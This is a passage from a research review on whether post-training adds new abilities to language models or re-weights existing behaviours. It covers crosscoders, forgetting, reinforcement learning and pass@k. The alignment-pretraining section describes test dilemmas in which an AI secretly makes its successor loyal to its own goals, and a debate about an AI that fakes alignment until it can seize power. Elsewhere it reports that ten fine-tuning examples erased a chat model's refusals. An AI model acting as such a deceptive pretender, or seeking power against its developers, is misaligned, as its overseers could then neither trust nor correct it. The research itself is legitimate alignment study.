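By this measure, the gain in safety is entirely superficial, while the gains in mathematics and truthfulness are only partly so. For the 7B and 13B models together, Chen and colleagues count 58% of the gain in mathematics and 78% of the gain in truthfulness as superficial. With the new output layer, the model showed its working in the pastry problem much as the chat model did, but gave the total as $894. Fine-tuning on the *LIMA* examples made the 13B model slightly more harmful, with a score of 4.61.

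Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measure information instead. They ask how short a computer program can be if it has access to the model's weights θ and must score at least δ on a task T:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length of P : score of P with access to θ ≥ δ }

By their definition, alignment is superficial if many tasks that need a long program without the model need only a short one with it. Nobody can compute the shortest program, so they look for short programs that contain a prompt, fine-tuning examples, or an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights. They use the model to compress the prompts and examples. The length of each program they find is an upper limit on C.

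Without adaptation, three base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%, and a program of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. On English-to-French translation, a 499-byte program raised Olmo3-7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations.

These results are consistent with the finding that accuracy keeps rising with more data. Vergara-Browne and colleagues include the target score in their definition because the last few points on a task may take any amount of information. Their results conflict more directly with those of Chen and colleagues. Retraining the output layer of Olmo3-7B produced programs that were longer and less accurate than the alternatives, so that method can fail even when a task needs little new information.

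Comparing checkpoints from before and after alignment gives a more mixed picture. With the best adaptation the researchers found, the base version of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, solved 58.4% of GSM8K problems, and that adaptation took about 6 gigabytes. After the developers' further training, the model reached 82.8%, and adaptation programs longer than about a kilobyte made little difference. The further training made good performance much easier to reach, but it also raised performance above the best the researchers could get from the base model. That training included GSM8K's training examples, which may explain part of both effects.

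If a short description can identify each behaviour, a short program can re-weight them, because changing the weights takes only a few numbers. But not every change that a short program can make is a re-weighting. For example, an instruction to write every answer backwards is short, but few people would say that a model following it had merely re-weighted its old behaviours.

### Looking for new features inside the chat model

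Researchers can also compare what happens inside the two models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, studied the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B with a crosscoder, a tool that describes both models' internal activations with one shared dictionary. For each text x, it approximates the activations h(x) at a middle layer as

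h_base(x) ≈ b_base + Σ_j f_j(x) d_j,base

h_chat(x) ≈ b_chat + Σ_j f_j(x) d_j,chat

Each dictionary entry j ideally stands for one concept, such as a joke or a request for a summary. Its strength f_j(x) is the same for both models, but each model has its own direction d_j. Training favours descriptions in which only about a hundred entries are active at a time. If an entry's direction is long for the chat model and has almost zero length for the base model, the entry appears to exist only in the chat model.

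The standard version of the method found 3,176 such chat-only entries, but most were artefacts rather than concepts that chat tuning had introduced. This version keeps descriptions simple by penalising the length of every direction, which can create false chat-only entries in two ways. If a concept is present but weak in the base model, the penalty may outweigh the benefit of representing it there, so its base-model direction shrinks to zero. The crosscoder can also split one shared concept into a chat-only entry and a base-only entry, since the penalty is the same either way. Minder and colleagues found pairs of such entries that pointed in exactly the same direction.

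To detect these errors, they measured how well each chat-only direction explained the base model's activations. A direction for a concept absent from the base model should explain almost nothing. They then trained a second crosscoder that keeps only the strongest entries in each batch of texts and doesn't penalize the length of the directions. It found far fewer chat-only entries, but most of them passed the test. These included entries for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings, and several triggers for refusal. One refusal trigger responded to a remark about disliking French people but not to a question about building a bomb.

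Minder and colleagues also tested whether the entries affect what the model writes. They added the chat versions of selected entries to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how much this closed the gap to the chat model's own predictions. Of the 3,176 entries in the second crosscoder that looked most specific to the chat model, the more specific half closed 50% of the gap near the start of a response, and the other half only 6%. Adding every entry in the dictionary closed 78% near the start but 59% over whole responses, so the dictionary doesn't capture much of the difference, especially later in a response.

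About 40% of the chat-only entries were active mainly on template tokens, the markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Replacing the base model's activations with the chat model's at these markers alone worked about as well as adding the more specific half of the entries. This fits the idea that the markers act as a cue that raises the weight of the assistant. But ordinary web text rarely contains these markers, so chat tuning has to create the link between them and the assistant, even if the assistant's behaviour existed before tuning.

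The number of chat-only entries does not show how much of alignment is re-weighting. Minder and colleagues point out that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a newly learned concept from an old one that has become active in different situations. Even a new concept might only re-weight old behaviours. For example, a new detector for harmful requests might make an existing kind of refusal more common. A model could also produce new behaviour by combining old concepts in a new way.

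*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends the method to models with different architectures and redesigns it to better find features exclusive to one model. However, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, note that crosscoders can find changed features that affect behaviour without showing that the intervention being studied caused the change. They recommend placebo controls. For chat tuning, one could train the base model for equally long on ordinary web text and count the features that appear new.

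## Fine-tuning models whose pretraining mixture is known

Developers rarely publish the full pretraining data of their models, so any list of a released model's behaviours is partly a guess. Some researchers avoid this problem by pretraining their own models on data in which they choose the behaviours and how common each one is. They then train the models further and compare their behaviour before and after. These experiments test the re-weighting view most directly, because the researchers fix the list of behaviours before they see the result. They can tell whether the later training changed how often the model shows each behaviour, altered the behaviours themselves or added new ones.

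### A thin layer over an old ability

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment of this kind with very small models. They built some of them with Tracr, a tool that translates a short program into the weights of a transformer. They trained others on strings from an artificial grammar, with tasks such as counting how often a letter occurs. In pretraining, most counting questions were about the letter a, and 0.1%, 10% or 30% were about b, depending on the model. Jain and colleagues then fine-tuned the models to count only b.

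Some of the fine-tuning strings had exactly one more b than a's, so a model could get the number of b's right by counting the a's and adding one. If b had been common in pretraining, the models learned to count b's properly, even when most but not all of the fine-tuning strings allowed this shortcut. This fits re-weighting, since fine-tuning strengthened an ability the models already had. If b had been rare, the models did well only on test strings where the shortcut worked, so they had apparently learned the shortcut instead.

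Several measurements supported this explanation. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate (small weight changes at each training step), deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a's and damaged the new ability. A linear classifier could also still predict the number of a's from the model's activations. Jain and colleagues call the added part a wrapper, meaning a small, localised change on top of an intact ability.

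A wrapper is a small change, but it isn't necessarily a re-weighting. On a string with four a's and nine b's, correct counting gives 4 or 9, depending on the letter. The wrapper gives 5, which no mix of the two correct behaviours produces.

Jain and colleagues also trained the fine-tuned models to count a's again. The old ability returned within 100 to 1,000 steps where b had been common, and in about 3,000 where b had been rare. A model that had originally learned to count b's needed 4,500 steps to learn to count a's, and succeeded only at the higher of two learning rates. So models that had once counted a's always learned to do it faster, but only modestly faster where the wrapper had formed.

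Fine-tuning did change the underlying computation under some conditions. At the higher learning rate, a tenth of the pretraining rate instead of a hundredth, the linear classifier became worse at reading the number of a's if b had been rare. The compiled model stopped attending to the a's only if the learning rate was high and the data contained no shortcut. The thin-wrapper result therefore depended partly on a low learning rate and on data that a wrapper could fit.

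In a more realistic experiment, Jain and colleagues took models that write short children's stories, fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists, and then trained them to write twists again. They compared the results with a model whose pretraining data contained no twists. The table shows the share of stories that another language model judged to contain a twist, for the fine-tuning method that suppressed twists best at the higher learning rate.

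| Steps of training to write twists | 0 | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists learned, then suppressed | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| No twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Both models started at the same rate, yet the same training affected them very differently at first. A model's current mixing weights therefore don't fully determine how it will respond to further training, including how easily a behaviour comes back.

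### Forgetting that can be undone

If fine-tuning mostly re-weights behaviours, then some of what a model seems to forget should still be there with a low weight, and the right prompt should be able to raise that weight. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan proposed in 2023 that fine-tuning shifts which task a model infers from its prompt. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites this work for the finding that a different prompt can restore lost abilities.

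In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested how much knowledge survives when a model appears to forget. They pretrained a model on the biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then taught it facts about 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

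To find out whether the facts were gone, Zheng and colleagues retrained the model on half of the original questions and tested it on the other half, whose answers it could not have learned from the retraining. Accuracy on the test half returned to almost 100% when they retrained the model from 150 steps into its training on the new people, and to 96% when they retrained it from the end of that training. The model had kept nearly all of the facts but had stopped using them to answer.

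Something similar happened with refusals. Llama-2-7B-Chat at first refused every harmful instruction in a test set. After fine-tuning on ten examples that gave it a new, obedient identity, it refused none. Fine-tuning on ten examples of refusals then brought the refusal rate back to about 99%. Ten examples are unlikely to have taught the model from scratch what to refuse, so the old behaviour had probably survived the first fine-tuning.

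Palit and colleagues explain in more detail how a model can lose access to facts it still stores. They also used invented biographies, but split the possible answers to each question, such as cities of birth, into two halves, one for people in group A and the other for people in group B. After pretraining on both groups, the model learned about new people whose answers all came from group B's half. Its recall of facts about group A collapsed, then partly recovered although group A never reappeared in training, and finally declined slowly.

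Recall collapsed because learning the new facts pushed the model's internal states in a common direction, which raised the scores of second-half answers for the old facts too. Adding c to the scores of all second-half answers multiplies their odds against first-half answers by e^c and leaves the odds within each half unchanged. In mixture terms, this re-weights two behaviours, answering from the first half and answering from the second. The actual shift was only roughly uniform. In a simplified mathematical model that showed the same pattern, most group-A facts still had the right answer ranked first within its own half when recall was lowest.

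The shift reversed because transformers rescale their internal states to a fixed size. As the common component grew, it left less room for the information specific to each person. This did no harm while the model's guesses about the new people were wrong, but once the model had learned the right answers, it could predict them better by shrinking the common component again. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the average change in the scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. That decline came from changes specific to each fact. A single factor for each half cannot describe these changes, so they altered the behaviours themselves.

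In OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, recall of old facts collapsed and then recovered when the model learned random facts about invented people, but did not recover when it learned which companies make certain real products. The kind of product gives a hint about the kind of manufacturer, so the common shift kept helping with the new facts and training never reversed it. Removing the largest component from each weight update restored recall of most of the old facts in both cases, though it also lowered recall of the new ones. Forgetting that looks permanent can therefore be largely a loss of access to facts the model still stores, at least in the one pretrained model the researchers tested.

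### One answer format takes over

Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, studied the same question for reinforcement learning. They pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on mathematical text and up to three collections of worked problems. Each collection has a recognisable format:

- TinyGSM answers with a Python function that always has the same name.
- OpenMathInstruct1 answers with Python code between special tags.
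- OpenMathInstruct2 answers in ordinary language.

The researchers then trained the models on school mathematics problems from GSM8K, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of format.

The shares in the pretraining data were a poor guide to the mixing weights, so researchers have to measure the weights from the model's output even when they choose the data. One mixture contained 12.3 million TinyGSM problems and four copies of the 1.8 million in OpenMathInstruct1, so TinyGSM made up 63% of the worked problems. But before reinforcement learning, the model used the TinyGSM format for 28% of its answers and the OpenMathInstruct1 format for 62%.

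Reinforcement learning with PPO then made one format dominate in nearly every case, usually within the first pass over the problems, and accuracy rose most at the same time. For the small models, the dominant format was usually TinyGSM, which was also the most accurate at the start. In the mixture just described, TinyGSM overtook OpenMathInstruct1 despite its lower initial share. But when Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1, the model began with similar shares and switched almost entirely to OpenMathInstruct1, although TinyGSM was still more accurate. The model's final accuracy was lower than in the other run.

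The objective itself does not call for such a takeover. With a reward of 0 or 1 and a KL penalty as weak as β = 0.001, the optimum derived in the section on preference tuning consists almost entirely of the source model's correct answers, in their original proportions. If a_k(x) is the share of format k's answers to question x that are correct, the format's new weight is

q(k|x) = p(k|x) a_k(x) / Σ_j p(j|x) a_j(x)

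TinyGSM started with 28% of the answers and OpenMathInstruct1 with 62%, so TinyGSM would have to be about 42 times as accurate as OpenMathInstruct1 to reach 95% of the answers in those two formats. In the run where OpenMathInstruct1 became the dominant format, TinyGSM was more accurate, so its share should have grown overall.

Zhao and colleagues also tried expert iteration, which fine-tunes the original model on its own correct answers and so aims roughly at this optimum. It shifted the mix only slightly towards one format, and it was less accurate than PPO. With a model pretrained on eight copies of TinyGSM, PPO reached 60% on GSM8K, while three rounds of expert iteration stayed below 45%. The takeover by one format under PPO therefore seems to come from how PPO trains the model, and the extra accuracy may come partly from changes beyond selecting answers the model already gave.

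Raising the KL penalty tenfold, from β = 0.001 to β = 0.01, preserved some of the answers in ordinary language, with similar accuracy. The formula gives nearly the same optimum for both values, so the stronger penalty probably made a difference by changing the path of training. Removing the penalty gave much the same results as the weaker one. With GRPO, another reinforcement learning method, one format took over even under the stronger penalty, often after a temporary drop in accuracy.

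The format a model moved to also depended on its size. On the mixture of all three collections, the 1-billion-parameter model moved to ordinary language, which started with the lowest share and was less accurate than TinyGSM, yet the model reached a higher final accuracy than the small one. Zhao and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at solving problems in ordinary language, while small ones rely on simple code. If so, the shift may depend on how accurate each format can become with training, which cannot be determined from its initial share or accuracy.

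The takeover made the model more reliable but less varied. For the small model trained on all three collections, majority-vote accuracy over 64 answers rose by about 5%. Pass@64, the share of problems with at least one correct answer among 64, fell slightly towards the end of training but remained stable under the stronger KL penalty.

Reinforcement learning also changed answers within a format. A small model pretrained on TinyGSM alone had no other format to switch to, but its accuracy still improved. Its programs also became more uniform. For example, it came to use one kind of quotation mark and more often copied the question into the program's description. One could call this re-weighting only by adding such habits to the list of behaviours after seeing the results.

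The improvement also carried over to harder problems. After training on GSM8K, the 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on all three collections went from 33.4% to 43.8% on MATH-500, and one pretrained on TinyGSM alone went from 4.8% to 9.6%. GPT-4.5 classified most of the errors that training had corrected as misread questions or faulty reasoning rather than arithmetic slips. Accuracy with a single answer per problem hardly improved on recent problems from AIME, a much harder competition.

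### Adding good and bad examples of AI to pretraining

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied how pretraining texts describe AI systems, which is closer to alignment than the behaviours in *Echo Chamber*, which are ways of writing out a solution. They compared models with 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of higher-quality data. They removed most discussion of AI from one model's data. For other models, they added synthetic documents, such as news stories and research papers, in which an AI faces a difficult choice and acts well or badly. In the main versions, these documents made up about 1% of the data throughout.

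The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices on the 2,671 questions that the synthetic documents were based on. Every model received the same post-training, on about two million example conversations and 270,000 preference pairs, both of which included some safety data.

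| Pretraining data | Before post-training | After | After, told to be helpful, honest and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7 | 34.9 | 33.5 |
| Most text about AI removed | 30.9 | 30.8 | 27.7 |
| Misaligned AI added throughout | 50.8 | 26.9 | 20.9 |
| Misaligned AI added only at the end | 73.5 | 45.7 | 42.6 |
| Aligned AI added throughout | 9.2 | 13.2 | 9.3 |
| Aligned AI added only at the end | 0.9 | 15.2 | 9.4 |

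The effects of pretraining differences partly survived post-training. The model pretrained throughout on text about aligned AI still took the misaligned action less than half as often as the ordinary model. But the gaps between models shrank, with rates of misaligned action ranging from 1% to 74% before post-training and from 13% to 46% afterwards.

These figures don't fit the strictest version of the re-weighting view, in which post-training acts like conditioning on the same evidence in every model. If the only two behaviours were an aligned and a misaligned AI, post-training would multiply the odds of a misaligned choice by the same factor for each model. The odds fell by about a third for the ordinary model, rose by half for the model given aligned-AI data throughout pretraining, and rose about twentyfold for the model given that data only at the end. Averaging over many questions can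 make a shared factor look different across models, and the test prompts before and after post-training differed slightly, but a shared factor should still move every model's odds in the same direction.

Adding text about misaligned AI throughout pretraining made the model less aligned than the ordinary one before post-training but more aligned afterwards. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. Adding the same kind of text only at the end of pretraining had no such benefit.

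Re-weighting among more than two behaviours might explain some of this. Tice and colleagues note that their post-training data dealt mainly with misuse and toxic content, whereas the test is about deception and the pursuit of power. If post-training mostly strengthened an assistant that refuses toxic requests but has no firm tendency on the test questions, it would pull all the models towards a middling rate. This explanation requires at least three behaviours, and nobody specified the third in advance.

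It's also unclear how general the behaviours were. Adding documents about aligned AI throughout reduced misaligned choices before post-training from 40% to 6% on 1,503 questions from a textbook that the synthetic documents did not draw on, so the model had not merely memorised the answers. Adding documents about misaligned AI throughout made no difference on these questions. Fiction about virtuous AI characters worked much less well than documents about specific dilemmas, and personality questionnaires showed little change in general traits such as extraversion. The documents seem to have taught the model how an AI acts in a certain kind of dilemma, more than they raised the weight of a generally good character.

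Because pretraining is expensive, Tice and colleagues trained each version only once. They did not use reinforcement learning. The models with added aligned text averaged 2 to 4 percentage points lower on seven tests of general ability. A model's choice between two written options may not predict what a more capable model would do when it can act.

A more basic objection came up in online discussion of these experiments. An aligned AI and one that only pretends to be aligned would behave identically in every story that ends before the pretender stops pretending. If each training text is equally probable under both behaviours, Bayes' rule leaves their relative odds unchanged, however many texts there are. The added documents might therefore make an openly bad AI less likely without lowering the odds of a patient pretender relative to an aligned AI.

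One reply was that stories could follow an AI for many years and show it passing up safe opportunities to take power. A pretender is less likely to behave this way, because waiting has drawbacks, such as a growing risk of discovery. The critic answered that a clever pretender might act only in situations that no developer would include in training, such as after reading a convincing argument that the method doesn't work. The reply weakens the objection for pretenders that would eventually act within the stories. For the others, the problem is identifiability, which more of the same data cannot solve.

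### Choosing the data mix to approach another model

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the pretraining mix and observed the resulting model. *Domain Mixture Design via Log-Likelihood Differences for Aligning Language Models* (2026) works in the other direction. Given a target model, it looks for a mix of training data that will move a base model towards it. The data come from the Pile, a public collection of text, and fall into 17 domains such as GitHub and Wikipedia. The weight of domain k is

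π_k ∝ π'_k exp((ℓ_target,k − ℓ_base,k)/τ)

where π'_k is the domain's usual share and ℓ is the average log probability per token that a model gives to text from the domain. The method therefore gives more weight to domains that the target predicts better than the base model does. The number τ controls how far the mix may depart from the usual one, as β does in preference tuning, and the formula has the same form as the optimum there. Since the differences change as the base model learns, the method estimates the weights repeatedly during a trial run, averages them, and then trains the model again with the averages.

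The researchers knew the true mix for one target because they had trained it themselves, with 76% of its data related to programming instead of the usual 19%. The estimated weights moved a short way toward the true mix. Their KL divergence from it was 0.56, compared with 0.72 for the usual shares. Getting closer is hard under the formula because, at τ = 1, raising code from 19% to 76% requires the target's advantage on code to exceed its advantage on other text by about 2.6 per token, a further factor of 13 in the probability of every token. So the method finds a useful direction for training, but it doesn't recover the target's mixing weights as a label-shift estimator would.

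The weights still brought the models closer together. The researchers trained NanoGPT, a 124-million-parameter model, for 10,000 steps and estimated its KL divergence from this target in bits per byte of text.

| Training method | Starting from random weights | Starting from a pretrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Usual data mix | 4.93 | 4.54 |
| Estimated data mix | 3.42 | 2.84 |
| Direct imitation of the target's predictions | 2.65 | 1.43 |

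Changing only the data mix achieved 66% of the improvement from direct imitation when training started from random weights, and 55% when it started from a pretrained model. It also brought NanoGPT closer to Google's larger Gemma-2B and CodeGemma-2B, although NanoGPT remained much further from them. The researchers have not yet thoroughly tested the method on aligned target models. An aligned model may differ from its base model mainly in how it answers users, and re-weighting domains such as GitHub and Wikipedia might do little to reproduce that difference.

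## Whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning ability or selects it

In *Echo Chamber*, reinforcement learning made small models converge on one way of writing solutions as their accuracy rose. Developers use the same kind of training, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), to make models better at mathematics and programming. The model attempts each problem several times, and a program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if its final answer is right or its code passes the tests, and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely.

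The standard algorithm is GRPO. It samples a group of attempts at a problem and gives attempt i, with reward r_i, the score

A_i = (r_i − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight attempts succeed, each success scores about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The algorithm raises the probability of attempts with positive scores and lowers the probability of the rest. The model learns only from its own attempts, so it may only be learning to pick solutions that the base model already produced some of the time. The question of the span therefore applies to reasoning too, as whether the model can also learn to solve problems that the base model could not solve.

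### What pass@k can show

The usual test is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a base model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, the chance that 256 attempts all fail is 0.99^256, or about 8%, so its pass@256 is about 92%. If training raises the success rate to 50%, pass@1 rises by 49 points but pass@256 rises by only about 8. The trained model is far more useful, but the base model could already solve the problem, so a rise in pass@1 doesn't show a new ability on its own. Researchers therefore compare the two models at large k.

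To estimate pass@k, they draw n attempts, count the c correct ones, and work out how often a random choice of k attempts would include a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

A base model that fails a problem at large k may still be able to solve it. After 256 failures in a row, its true success rate could be as high as 1.2% (the upper end of a 95% interval), and a weight ratio of 43 would raise that to 50%. A language model also gives every possible response some positive probability, so pass@k approaches 100% on every problem as k grows. The test can therefore only show which problems a model can solve in a given number of attempts.

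### Where the base model catches up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied this test to Llama-3.1-8B and to Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They used six mathematics benchmarks, from the school problems of GSM8K to the AIME competition, and made similar comparisons for programming and for problems with pictures. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead at k = 128. Two trained models known for strong AIME results started with a lead of up to nearly 30% over their base models, which still overtook them as k rose.

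Lucky guesses could produce this pattern. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the correct one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had solved 25 such problems, 24 of them with at least one valid chain of reasoning. The trained model had also solved 25, 23 of them with valid reasoning. For AIME, they first removed problems that the base model could occasionally answer without any reasoning, which left 18 of 30. Among the rarely solved problems they could judge, the base model had valid reasoning for five of six and the trained model for four of six. Programming tests are nearly impossible to pass by guessing, and the curves for those tests had the same shape.

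The base model also solved most of the problems that the trained model solved. On AIME, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the base model could solve 19 of the 20 that the trained model solved.

The size of the effect depends on how long training lasts. The table gives pass@1 and pass@256, in percent, over the course of one GRPO run on 2,000 competition problems.

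| Training steps | Training problems | New problems of the same kind | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 / 67.2 | 10.2 / 69.1 | 34.5 / 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 / 66.3 | 25.1 / 68.3 | 74.4 / 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 / 65.3 | 27.1 / 66.6 | 75.4 / 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 / 64.3 | 28.3 / 63.9 | 76.3 / 95.4 |

After 150 steps, the base model leads the trained model by about one point at k = 256 on the competition problems and is slightly behind on MATH500. The five other algorithms that Yue and colleagues tried all ended up slightly ahead of the base model on MATH500. The evidence therefore better supports the finding that pass@256 barely changes while pass@1 more than doubles. Pass@256 clearly falls only later, by which time the model has gone through the same 2,000 problems almost 29 times. From step 150 on, it improves much more on those problems than on new ones, so part of what it learns then is probably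 specific to the training set.

With rewards of 0 and 1, the KL-penalised optimum raises the success rate on every problem that the base model ever solves, so pass@k should rise at every k. But if training re-weights a few strategies by the same ratios on every problem, pass@k can fall on some of them. Suppose that only a rare strategy solves a certain problem, and that the base model uses it 10% of the time and succeeds with it one time in five. The success rate is then 2%, and pass@256 is 99%. If training favours another strategy that works better on most problems and cuts use of the rare one to 0.01%, pass@256 on this problem falls to 0.5%.

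An average over problems can hide gains behind losses. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) counted both in *The Invisible Leash?* and found that, after training, more questions went from having a verified solution to having none than the reverse. Some questions were solved only after training, so the questions a trained model can solve are only approximately a subset of those its base model can solve.

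Yue and colleagues also measured how probable the trained model's solutions were under the base model. For two AIME problems, the base model assigned them about the same average probability per token as its own more likely solutions. This is weaker evidence than the counts, because an average over a thousand tokens can hide the two or three unlikely tokens that the solution depends on.

The test can detect an expansion of reasoning ability. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, scored well above its base model at every k. This method, called distillation, brings in solutions from outside, whereas RLVR relies on the model's own attempts.

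### Getting similar results without reinforcement learning

If RLVR mostly makes good solutions more frequent, some other way of selecting them should work about as well. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried one that needs no training and no answer checker. They raise the base model's probability for each whole response to a power α and rescale:

q(y|x) ∝ p(y|x)^α

Raising the base model's response probabilities to the power α = 4 and renormalising makes a response that was twice as likely as another 16 times as likely. This sharpened distribution is the KL-penalised optimum for β = 1/3 when the reward is log p(y|x), the base model's log probability, so responses are rewarded only for being likely under the base model.

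Sharpening whole responses differs from sampling at a low temperature, which sharpens each token's probabilities separately. Suppose a model starts with "A" 40% of the time and always continues the same way, and starts with "B" 60% of the time and splits evenly between two continuations. The most likely response starts with "A". With α = 4, sharpening whole responses picks "A" 61% of the time, while sharpening token by token picks it only 16% of the time, because it doesn't account for the later split after "B".

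Nobody can compute the rescaling over all possible responses, so Karan and Du approximate it. Much as QAlign does, they rewrite a response from a random point onwards and accept or reject the new version, but they use the base model's probabilities instead of a reward to decide. This takes almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with one final answer per problem.

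| | Base | Low temperature | Sharpened responses | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval (programming) | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |

For the Qwen models, sharpening closed about 87% of the gap between the base model and GRPO on MATH500, and low temperature alone closed more than half of it. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning therefore comes from comparing it with a base model sampled without lowering the temperature. GRPO barely improved Phi, so sharpening's better result there is weak evidence. Sharpening also kept the base model's variety, so its pass@k on MATH500 stayed above GRPO's for every k above 1.

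Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Sample Where You Struggle* that the sharpened distribution differs from the base model's mainly at a few points in a response where the next token is uncertain. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) shows that setting just the first two tokens of a response can make a base model perform about as well as its RL-trained version. The paper traces these opening cues to associations in the training data, and changing those associations can remove a cue's effect. We would expect this from Bayes' rule if careful reasoning is an existing behaviour and certain openings are much more common in it than in the model's other behaviours.

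*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) examines the internals of nine pairs of models. Each pair consists of a base model and a thinking model, which is trained to reason at length before it answers.

1. They sorted the sentences in the thinking model's solutions into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking an intermediate result or setting a subgoal.
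2. For each kind, they found a direction that makes the base model produce such steps when added to its internal activations.
3. They let the base model write a solution while the thinking model followed along. Wherever the two disagreed about the next token, they identified the kind of step from the thinking model's internal state and added the matching direction to the base model.

For four models trained only with reinforcement learning, this hybrid closed an average of 76% of the gap between the base and thinking models, with steering on only 5% to 12% of tokens. For the five models that had learned wholly or partly by imitating written reasoning (distillation), it closed 11%. Replacing the learned directions with random ones made the hybrid worse than the base model, and steering towards randomly chosen kinds of step closed only 20% to 28% of the gap. Venhoff and colleagues conclude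 that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows, while distillation teaches it new ones.

The 32-billion-parameter hybrid closed 94% of the gap on GSM8K but only 60% on MATH500, which is harder. The base model also relied on the thinking model to choose when and how to intervene each time. A model can also have an internal representation of a behaviour without showing the behaviour. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) found nearly the same direction for backtracking, or abandoning a line of thought, in a base model and a reasoning model. Adding that direction made the reasoning model backtrack, but not the base model.

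In a mixture over whole responses, the model picks one behaviour and draws the entire solution from it. The hybrid switches between kinds of step within a solution. Choosing when to use each step is therefore not re-weighting in this sense, even if the base model can already produce every step, because a well-chosen sequence of those steps can be a solution that the base model would almost never write.

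### Combining skills the model already has

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested this with invented functions on strings of letters. One function might reverse a word, turning "cat" into "tac", and another might double each letter, giving "ccaatt". Applying both in turn gives "ttaacc", which a model cannot produce by applying only one function or the other.

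The model had learned the individual functions before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning on problems that combine functions then taught it combinations it had not seen, including chains of more functions than any it had practised. The skill also carried over to a different task for which the model knew the individual operations but had never practised combining them. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these effects.

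Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found something similar in Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. They described each solution by the shape of its expression and found that trained models could use shapes absent from training. Performance depended on the expression's shape as well as its length, and some lopsided shapes stayed difficult throughout. Pass@k alone would not have revealed this.

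Other experiments failed to teach models to combine skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often reached more than 69% accuracy on two mathematical skills after practising each separately, but in almost all cases failed on problems that needed both. On problems that needed a new kind of strategy, accuracy mostly stayed near zero. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained models on chains of three to five algebra problems. When earlier supervised training had included some two-part chains, reinforcement learning extended the skill to longer ones. Without those two-part chains, reinforcement learning achieved nothing, although the model could solve each part. The paper notes that this result is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' findings.

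Differences in the training problems may explain much of the disagreement. *OMEGA* rewarded skills only in isolation, so nothing encouraged the model to combine them, whereas Yuan and colleagues rewarded combinations. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) supports this explanation, finding that practice on combined tasks also improves individual skills, while practice on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks. In *Select and Improve*, the model did practise on combinations, but without the two-part examples it probably got so few long chains right that it had almost nothing to learn from.

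### Problems at the edge of a model's ability

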